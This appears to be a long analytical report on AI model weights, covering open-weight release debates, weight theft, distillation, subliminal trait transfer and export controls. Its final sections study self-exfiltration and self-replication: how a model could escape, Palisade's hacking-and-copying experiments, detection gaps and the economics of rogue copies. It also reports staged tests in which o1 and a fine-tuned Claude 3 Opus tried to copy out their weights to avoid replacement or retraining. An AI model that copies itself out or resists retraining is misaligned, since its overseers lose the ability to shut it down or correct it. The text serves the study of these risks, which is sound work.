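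Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried more that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights.

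Amodei thought open weights were potentially more dangerous than closed ones when it came to misuse, because guardrails and monitoring are difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. In the statement, Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei also allowed for technical progress, mentioning work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules.

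The two sides disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more, and gave biology as the example. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a virus of pandemic potential with widely available materials, but a defence would take years even in the best case, as vaccines did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

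A rough way to compare the fields is to ask whether defenders can finish their work before attackers have an unguarded model of the same ability. If closed models reach some capability L months before open ones do, and defenders with access to the closed models need D months to act on it, they have time when

D < L

For many software flaws D may be short, since a company can find a flaw and release a patch within weeks. It is much longer for equipment that nobody updates, such as old industrial controllers. For a new pathogen, D is years on Amodei's account, far longer than any recent estimate of L. The letter's signatories could answer that many defenders cannot get or afford the best closed models, so they cannot start work without open release. This reply is good in cybersecurity but weaker in biology, where a defender who has the right model still has to test, manufacture and distribute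 a vaccine.

Neither side offered measurements, and both had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell the chips, computing power and software that people use to run open ones. Their practical proposals differ less than their arguments suggest, since the signatories also call for rigorous evaluation. But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wants the testing done first. Waiting for harm before acting is often sensible when a maker can withdraw its product, but once weights are published, the people causing harm already have copies that the maker can't withdraw.

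### Marginal risk and the shrinking gap

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model also has to ask what difference this particular release would make. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way of answering in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst starts with a specific threat and works out how large the risk would be without open models, and what defences already exist. Next comes evidence of how much open models add to the risk, and an estimate of how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Finally the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. The addition is the marginal risk. If R(S) is the expected harm from the threat when attackers have the set of tools S, then the marginal risk of releasing a model m is

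ΔR = R(S with m added) − R(S)

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found the research insufficient to determine the marginal risk for several threats, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Many studies had shown that a model could help with something harmful but had not checked whether a search engine would have helped as much. The framework is useful mainly because it makes that omission obvious.

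Much depends on what S includes. By the earlier estimates from Raschka and Epoch AI, open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months overall and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Although anyone can already pay to use a better closed model, publishing one as good as the best open model may still add to what an attacker can do, because operators of closed services filter and monitor their use. An attacker may get much less from such a service than from the model's weights, as in the earlier invented example where safeguards cut a strong model's success from 40% to 5%. For that attacker, the better comparison is with the best model already available without safeguards, which is usually the previous open-weight release.

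Estimates of the gap also vary with the test. In its technical report on V4, DeepSeek presented the model as competitive with leading American models. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, chose its own tests in advance and found V4 weaker on several that DeepSeek's report had left out, including one for cybersecurity. A developer launching a product has reason to choose tests on which its model does well, but if asked to show that the weights are safe to publish, it would have reason to prefer tests of dangerous capability on which the model does badly. DeepSeek's tiers depend on comparisons of dangerous capability.

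Even an accurate measure of marginal risk has a weakness when developers use it one release at a time. Suppose R₀ is the risk before a series of n releases and Rₙ the risk after the last of them. The marginal risks add up to

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

so a rule that permits any release adding no more than some small amount ε allows n releases to add as much as nε. To take invented figures, suppose novices using the best open model succeed at some attack 2% of the time, and each new release raises this by two percentage points. Ten developers in turn could each say truthfully that their model made little difference. After the tenth release, the rate would be 22%. This is the problem that OpenAI's researchers foresaw when they judged that gpt-oss would add little to existing open models.

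Competition makes the problem worse. If a rival is likely to publish a similar model within a few months, a company that holds its weights back delays the risk only by those months and loses customers in the meantime. Each developer can reason this way about the others, and each may be correct. The result would change only if they all held back, which is one argument for testing requirements that apply to everyone. Amodei wrote that such testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

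DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness, because both of the models it compares against keep improving. A model that belongs in L3 in December could belong in L2 by March if the closed developers release something better, and in L1 once a rival publishes stronger weights, even though the model itself hasn't changed. In practice the tiers may delay releases more than they limit them. The delay has some value, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time. Only the red lines could stop the gradual increase in risk, since they are meant to mark a level that no release may reach, whatever other companies have done. As long as DeepSeek sets them by expert judgment and doesn't disclose the safety margins, outsiders cannot tell how much of the margin each release uses.

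## Theft of weights and imitation by distillation

Weights that a developer keeps private can still be stolen. A competitor can also copy much of the model's behavior by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. A thief gets the original weights, including every tendency that training left in them, while distillation produces different weights that behave similarly in the situations they were trained on.

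### What a thief gets and still needs

Given the same input, software and numerical settings, an exact copy of the weights assigns the same probability to every possible next token as the original does, so the thief loses none of the model's capability. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, lists only two other things the thief would need: the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

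Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would pay for about 16 trillion tokens.

A modest organisation could afford the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, needs at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. Sixteen chips, or two ordinary servers, would leave some memory for the calculations and cost about $770 a day at the rental price assumed earlier of two dollars per chip per hour. RAND's list leaves out staff, although someone has to split the model across the chips and keep it running. Free software does this for well-known open architectures, but a thief might have to rewrite it for a private one.

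Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring, as can anyone who downloads an open model. Theft may be worse than open release in one respect, because a developer that plans to publish weights can first filter the training data and test what attackers could do with the model, while a stolen model may not have had this preparation. The most useful model to steal might be one that the developer deliberately trained to comply with every request, like OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss, because the thief would have no refusals to remove.

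### How long the copying takes

A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second, sending it takes

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

A connection ten times faster would cut this to just over two hours. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would halve the time again, usually with some loss of quality.

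RAND regards the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to notice or prevent. If a company limited each machine holding the weights to one megabit per second of outgoing data, copying a terabyte of weights from one machine would take about 93 days. A language model can work within tight limits because its output is mostly text. A thousand-token answer is roughly four kilobytes, so a terabyte equals 250 million such answers. A popular service may well send that many in total, but no single machine needs to. A limit on network traffic would not stop an employee from copying the file to a portable drive and walking out with it, so RAND also recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to read them in full.

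### RAND's security levels and where developers stand

The security levels that companies and governments now use to discuss weight theft come from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for five categories of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each category.

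| Level | Attackers the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The levels are judgments about attacks that mostly haven't happened. RAND describes its feasibility scores as rough averages of expert opinion, and few of the experts commented on every method.

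On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. At either level, the developers could probably keep out most criminals but not a determined government.

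Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact level, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point. According to Faisal, in its August risk report the company treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as outside the scope of its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, had independently guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

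Better security is expensive and slows developers down. Weights are hard to steal from a machine cut off from the internet, but a company cannot easily use such a machine to sell the model's answers. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes security teams trying to tighten protection without slowing development. An outside group, the SL5 Task Force, is working to turn the highest security level into a standard that companies could adopt. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that governments should require it.

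### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that an outside attacker stole the weights of a frontier model. The closest cases are leaks of weights that developers had already shared. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, and somebody soon posted them publicly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND regards at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then near the frontier.

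Attackers have reached less valuable weights. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. It told customers that the attackers had obtained "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says these included unfinished model weights. Neither account names the owners or suggests that these were frontier models. Still, the intrusions show that the security of a developer's weights also depends on other companies' defences. In the second, the attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

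The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A government that stole weights would have good reason to use them quietly. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appeared in public. This test would not catch a thief who kept the model private. Even a victim who discovered the theft might prefer not to announce it.

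### Who would steal weights, and what chips would let them do

Banerjee considers several of the possible motives for theft weak. Selling access to a stolen model would rarely be profitable, because a thief with few chips could not match the developer's prices. The weights would reveal the architecture but little about how the developer had trained the model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for them, but Banerjee doubts that they would keep that value while open-weight models are only months behind. Activists might steal weights to publish them, but governments would probably avoid doing so because of the diplomatic consequences of being caught.

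Misuse is a stronger motive, because someone who wants help with a weapon or with mass surveillance could train the model to stop refusing and use it unobserved. Banerjee's list also includes a model that steals its own weights, which raises separate questions.

According to Banerjee, the most valuable model to steal is an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. A rival developer can already buy access to a released model or download one nearly as good, but it can get an unreleased model only by stealing it. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes the company's AI research five times as fast, and argues that a country that stole it could use it to overtake the United States.

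How much the thief would gain depends on chips. Research also involves waiting for experiments, and a laboratory with few chips waits longer. Suppose a fraction f of its research time goes on experiments that the stolen model cannot shorten, and the model makes everything else s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

With s = 5, a laboratory that spends a tenth of its time waiting would work about 3.6 times as fast, and one that spends half its time waiting only about 1.7 times as fast. These fractions are invented, but they show why a model that gives its developer a fivefold gain could give a thief much less.

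Scarce chips also make weights more attractive to steal, because the victim has already done the training. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model may have plenty to run one. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many copies a thief can run, and how quickly it can build a better model, more than whether it can use the stolen one at all. The shortage is a serious obstacle to winning a research race, but the two servers described above would be enough for a group that only needs advice on a pathogen.

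The behaviour of ordinary criminals is consistent with this. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which attackers steal a company's credentials for a hosted model and resell the access. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The criminals get to use the victim's chips as well as the model, which suits people who want quick money. But the service's filters may still apply, and the access ends when someone notices the charges. A person planning something that takes months, or that a filter would block, has more reason to want the weights themselves.

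### How distillation differs from theft

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. They send the teacher a large set of prompts x₁ to x_N, collect its answers y₁ to y_N, and adjust the student's weights to make those answers more probable. The student's loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log P_student(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers uses the same calculation as ordinary training, except that the text comes from the teacher. If developers can see the teacher's probability for every possible token, as its owners can, they can also train the student to match those probabilities, which teaches it more per example. Customers of a closed service usually see only the answers.

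The student may be smaller than the teacher and have a different architecture, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's. The loss depends only on the prompts in the set, so training does not directly control what the student will do on other prompts. For example, a thief who copies the file also copies the response to Banerjee's secret phrase, but a distiller who never happens to send the phrase would probably end up with a student that does not respond to it.

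Distillation also gets around the defences against theft. Ten million answers of a thousand tokens each come to about 40 gigabytes, one twenty-fifth of the terabyte file, and leave the company as normal output to customers. The developer therefore has to recognise the customer's purpose, for example by spotting many accounts that send similar prompts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily but will find it much harder to stop people from buying third parties' conversations with a model.

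Distillation can transfer only what the student model is able to learn, and low-cost successes such as Muennighoff and colleagues' depended on a capable base model. Like theft, distillation can produce a model without the original's safeguards. The student runs without the teacher's filters, and if its developers discard every answer in which the teacher refused, it has no refusals to imitate.

### The US advisory of September 2026

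On 8 September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models on an "industrial scale". IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. Despite the word "Stealing" in the headline, the agencies did not allege that anyone had taken weights.

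In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Martindale reports that after the advisory, China warned it would take "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

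The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies can easily settle this, because that would require training the same student model with and without the teacher's answers. If the official is right, the short lag between open and closed models depends partly on companies selling access to the closed ones, and securing the weights better would not lengthen it.

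### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

A developer who checks a teacher's answers before training a student on them may still fail to keep out the teacher's bad tendencies. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

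To test misalignment, the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. They used the resulting model to generate number lists and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time. The original model gave none, and students trained on numbers from harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

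The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not have this effect on a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This makes it unlikely that the numbers contained a hidden message that any model could decode.

The researchers also proved a result that helps explain the condition. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher has since moved a small distance d, so that its weights are θ₀ + d. On any input, its output has changed by about Jd, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on the output at θ₀. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its own weights move by

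s = ηJᵀJd

with η again the step size. How far this step agrees with the teacher's change is given by

s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers can therefore move it towards the teacher's preferences about animals. A student that started from different weights has a different J, and the teacher's d is not a meaningful direction for it. The proof covers only one small step and does not establish the size of the effect, so the experiments are still needed to show that it matters in real models.

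These results complicate the claim that weights carry misaligned tendencies, because a tendency can pass from one model to another without anyone copying the teacher's weights. A company could keep its weights perfectly secure and still pass a fault to its next model by training it on the previous model's outputs. Inspecting those outputs might not reveal the fault.

But the numbers had this effect only because the student already had nearly the same weights as the teacher. They had no such effect on an unrelated model. After training, the tendency was in the student's own weights, so weights are still where a tendency is stored, even though it can spread without anyone copying the file. This hidden route matters most to developers who build successive models on one base, and to people who fine-tune an open model on the outputs of another version of it. It should matter much less to a Chinese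 company distilling Claude into its own base model. The company's model could still pick up tendencies that are visible in Claude's answers, since Betley and colleagues' insecure code had its effect without any shared base.

### What export controls can do

A government can require a licence before a company sends weights abroad. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 requiring this for the weights of certain advanced closed models, with an exemption for published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

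In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The order treated the use of a hosted model as an export, so it applied even if the weights did not move. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the government approved a limited release of the company's strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

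The episode shows how much control a government has while one company holds the weights. After a single letter, every customer in the world lost access to two frontier models within days. Restricting access can also make distillation harder, because distillation requires the model's answers, but it does not stop theft, because thieves ignore licensing rules. Export rules help against theft mainly if they push companies to improve their security, or if chip controls limit what a thief can do with the weights afterwards.

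Khawam argues that once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Governments can still put pressure on the companies that host the files or rent out computing power. Some of the measures US officials considered against Chinese open models in 2026 took this approach. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting the models, and quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Such measures could keep a model out of mainstream American products, but a person who already has the file can still run it at home.

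Licensing the publication itself would be more effective, because it would apply before the first download. Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, hold back American research and do little about misuse inside the United States. A US licence would also not directly bind Chinese developers that publish from China, where the best open-weight models now come from.

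## Models that copy or move their own weights

People can steal a model's weights or imitate its behaviour through distillation. A capable enough model might also copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. This is the only way for weights to leave their safeguards that could start with the model's own goals. If self-exfiltration is possible, a misaligned model could escape its developer's control without anyone stealing, leaking or deciding to publish its weights.

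### Leike's essay on self-exfiltration

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the idea prominent in September 2023, when developers were starting to test models for worrying abilities such as helping with weapons and persuading people. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), he argued that for misalignment the key question was whether a model could steal its own weights.

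The argument depends on whether a developer can control a model when something goes wrong. Leike defines control as the ability to take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. A developer generally has this control while the model runs on the developer's own servers. The model can still do harm there, but the developer can stop it once they notice. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the developer has to find whoever administers the machine and persuade them to act, and there may be backups that nobody ever finds.

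According to Leike, a model could escape by persuading an employee to copy its weights, tricking an employee into copying them, or exploiting flaws in the computers that run it. A model that can do none of these cannot escape, whatever its goals. If a model can do any of them, the developer has to make sure that it does not try to, so security depends partly on alignment. This is an early form of the argument that model-level alignment is necessary.

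Leike did not think escape would necessarily be catastrophic. An escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones, because training a successor takes many chips and world-class skill. It might instead find a niche that paid for its computing, possibly through crime. Tighter security makes escape less likely, but any model that escapes despite it is more capable.

### Four events that people call escape

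News reports and forum posts use words like "escape" for events that differ in where the weights end up.

| What happens | Where the weights end up | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies its own weights out | On computers its developer does not control | Whoever controls those computers |
| A model installs another model's weights | The installed model's weights are on a new machine; the installer's have not moved | The new machine's owner, for the installed copy |
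| A model acts on outside systems over a network | On its developer's servers | The developer |
| A person downloads an open model and leaves it running | On that person's computers, or machines they rent or hack | That person, or whoever controls the machines |

The claim that risk travels with weights applies fully to a model that copies its own weights out, because the copy is exact and includes everything that training left in them. Copying the file also takes little computing. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether a model could instead reproduce by training a new model on its own output. In an experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained models, the new model learned only part of the original's knowledge, and the training took billions of tokens and days of computing. Hintze concluded that large models cannot feasibly reproduce this way for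 now.

When a model installs a different model, only the installed model's abilities and tendencies reach the new machine. If Claude installs Alibaba's Qwen somewhere, the result behaves like Qwen following the instructions Claude left for it. Those instructions could describe a harmful aim, but the aim would be in the prompt, and Qwen would not gain Claude's greater ability.

A model's attack on outside systems from its developer's servers may show that its weights carry dangerous abilities and tendencies, but it does not show that the weights have left their safeguards. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026. In a forum debate about the incident, *But have the weights left the server*, commenters pointed out that AI companies usually keep weights on different machines from those where agents run code.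 None of them knew of any disclosure that weights had left, although the opening post argued that OpenAI should have to prove they had not. One commenter described an intermediate possibility, in which the agent's software moves elsewhere and uses stolen credentials to keep calling the model on the developer's servers. If the developer noticed, it could stop this by cancelling the credentials.

A downloaded model is already separated from its developer's safeguards. Leike described open models as "already exfiltrated" on release. The claim that weights carry the risk therefore applies to them too, although a person, rather than the model, moves the weights and decides to leave the model unsupervised.

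### The stages of a successful escape

To escape and keep running, a closed model would have to obtain its weights, acquire computing power elsewhere, get itself running there, and withstand attempts to shut it down. RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) tested skills in each of these four areas. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each.

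Good scores on separate tasks can overstate how likely a model is to complete the whole sequence. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of completing each stage after the one before, the chance of completing them all is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

so a model with an even chance at every stage would get through all four about 6% of the time. The allowance of ten attempts also matters. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on a single attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In some stages a model could try repeatedly, but a failed attempt to take weights from a guarded server might alert the developer.

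In the same year, Pan and colleagues gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy of itself there in 70% of trials. The experiment tested whether a model could install itself, but not whether it could break into a protected machine.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, count Pan's study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. They rate the ability "speculative", which is their label for the state of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Neither study tested sustained replication against realistic obstacles. The review includes only studies found by August 2025, so it omits the experiment that combined hacking with copying.

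### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, reported more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into another machine and install a working language model on it. The researchers built the target machines, gave each one easily exploited flaw, and added no defences. The agent received one prompt describing its task and no further help. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

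The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy theirs, because the researchers accessed them over the internet and the weights stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers instead had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from a copy already on the starting machine.

| Model running the attack | Weights it had to install | Runs without a refusal | Success |
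|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable in a test of capability. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72%. The samples are small, and GPT-5.4's true success rate when it doesn't refuse could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. But the rise from Opus 4, released in May 2025, to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is much too large to be chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

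Breaking in was often easier than getting a model to run afterwards. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 of its runs but got a working model running in only six. Much of Opus 4.6's advantage came from being better at the routine work of moving a large file, installing software and fixing errors.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three hops took two hours and 41 minutes, each involved a different kind of flaw, and no person intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which the researchers restarted from a saved copy at each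 hop, only 9% of attempts succeeded at the second hop and 6% at the third.

The open models copied their own weights, but the 81% figure is for a model installing another model's weights. In some runs the agent, most often Opus 4.6, found the same weights on Hugging Face and downloaded them instead of copying the file it had. To run an open model on a new machine, an agent needs to transfer only the instructions, because the weights are already available nearly everywhere.

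### What the test targets leave out

The experiment omits what is probably the hardest stage for a closed model, obtaining its weights. The developer keeps them on guarded servers, and a frontier model's weights may take up many times the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which would make the transfer slower and easier to notice. Leike expected running a copy to be easier than stealing one, because far more people can do it. Palisade's results are consistent with this but do not show how close any closed model is to stealing its own weights.

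Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Real companies have firewalls and intrusion alarms, and their web applications rarely store passwords that give direct access to the underlying machine, as the test applications did. The prompt also named the target. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a vulnerable machine with suitable chips, which the researchers think is the main obstacle to replication there. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

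Researchers disagree about how easily anyone would notice a copy. Hintze thinks current models are so large that their covert spread would be easy to detect. Air and colleagues accept that large file transfers and heavy chip use are visible signs, but reply that companies working with AI routinely move large models. Their agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a defender could not look for a single pattern. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report. Both views may be right about different hosts. A hospital would probably notice if its imaging server began to run a language model, but a cloud company that rents out thousands of chips for that purpose might not.

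The experiment was also not designed to show whether a model would try to replicate without being told to, since the prompt ordered it to. Evidence about that comes from staged tests. When OpenAI's o1 found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement, it tried to copy out what it took to be its weights in 2% of cases, according to the extract in *OpenAI o1 System Card* on Simon Willison's Weblog. Air and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was fine-tuned on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In AISI's tests, no model had tried to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025, although models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*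 (2026) reports no confirmed incidents outside controlled research. As with other misaligned behaviour, the tendency depends heavily on circumstances, but the Claude experiment suggests that training can make it much stronger.

Developers have made replication less important in their safety policies as models have improved at it. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it in 2024, and by 2026 had dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. One possible justification, from Leike's essay, is that replication skills matter little while the weights are secure. That reasoning does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

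### Money, chips and hosts

A critic who thinks safety is a property of whole systems can accept all these results and still object that a file of weights cannot keep itself running. A copy needs chips and electricity, so either somebody has to pay for them or the copy has to run on a machine whose owner has not noticed it. Its survival would therefore depend on cloud companies, banks, network administrators and the police.

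METR addressed this problem in 2024 with its "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues summarise as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a similar agent that earns its own money, spends it on computing, and moves to new hosts when it loses old ones. Such an agent survives only if its income covers its costs, which depend on the size of its model. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, running a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would cost roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, and a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B roughly $3,600 to $5,800. The sixteen chips assumed earlier for a model with a trillion weights would cost about $23,000 a month. One modest fraud a month might support the smallest of these models, but a frontier model would need a steady income, which banks and cloud companies would have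 many chances to interrupt.

A copy on a hacked machine pays nothing, but it lasts only until the owner finds it. Suppose that a copy tries n machines before somebody shuts it down, that a share h of those machines are vulnerable and have suitable chips, and that it succeeds on a suitable machine with probability p. The average number of new copies it leaves is

R = n × h × p

and the population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below it, as with an infection. With Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three and one attempt an hour for ten days, n is 240 and R is 80h. The copies would then multiply if more than one in 80 of the machines they tried were suitable. If owners found each copy within six hours, R would be only 2h, and more than half the machines would have to be suitable. Real defences would lower p, and a sensible agent would rule out unsuitable machines quickly, so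 these figures are only an illustration. They suggest that network owners have a great deal of influence, and that they lose most of it if they take ten days to react.

Palisade published a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets, which in effect sets h to 1. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026) reports that at Opus's success rate the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. That scenario also assumes that Opus's own weights spread. In the actual experiment Opus installed Qwen, so the next attack would have succeeded at Qwen's 19% rate rather than Opus's 81%.

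The usual reply to the objection about resources is that smaller models keep getting better. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip and did as well as GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test, and Air and colleagues expect models of its size to fit on consumer hardware. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that smaller, cheaper open models can match frontier models when paired with more sophisticated software. An escaped frontier model might also save money by running a small open model instead of itself.

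This reply is good evidence that replication will take fewer resources, but weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. Small models survive most easily, but they are also the least able to do something that nobody could stop. If a frontier model sets up a small model to continue in its place, the small model will lack its abilities. The danger would grow if a model small enough to hide could also do lasting damage, which depends on how quickly small models gain today's frontier abilities.

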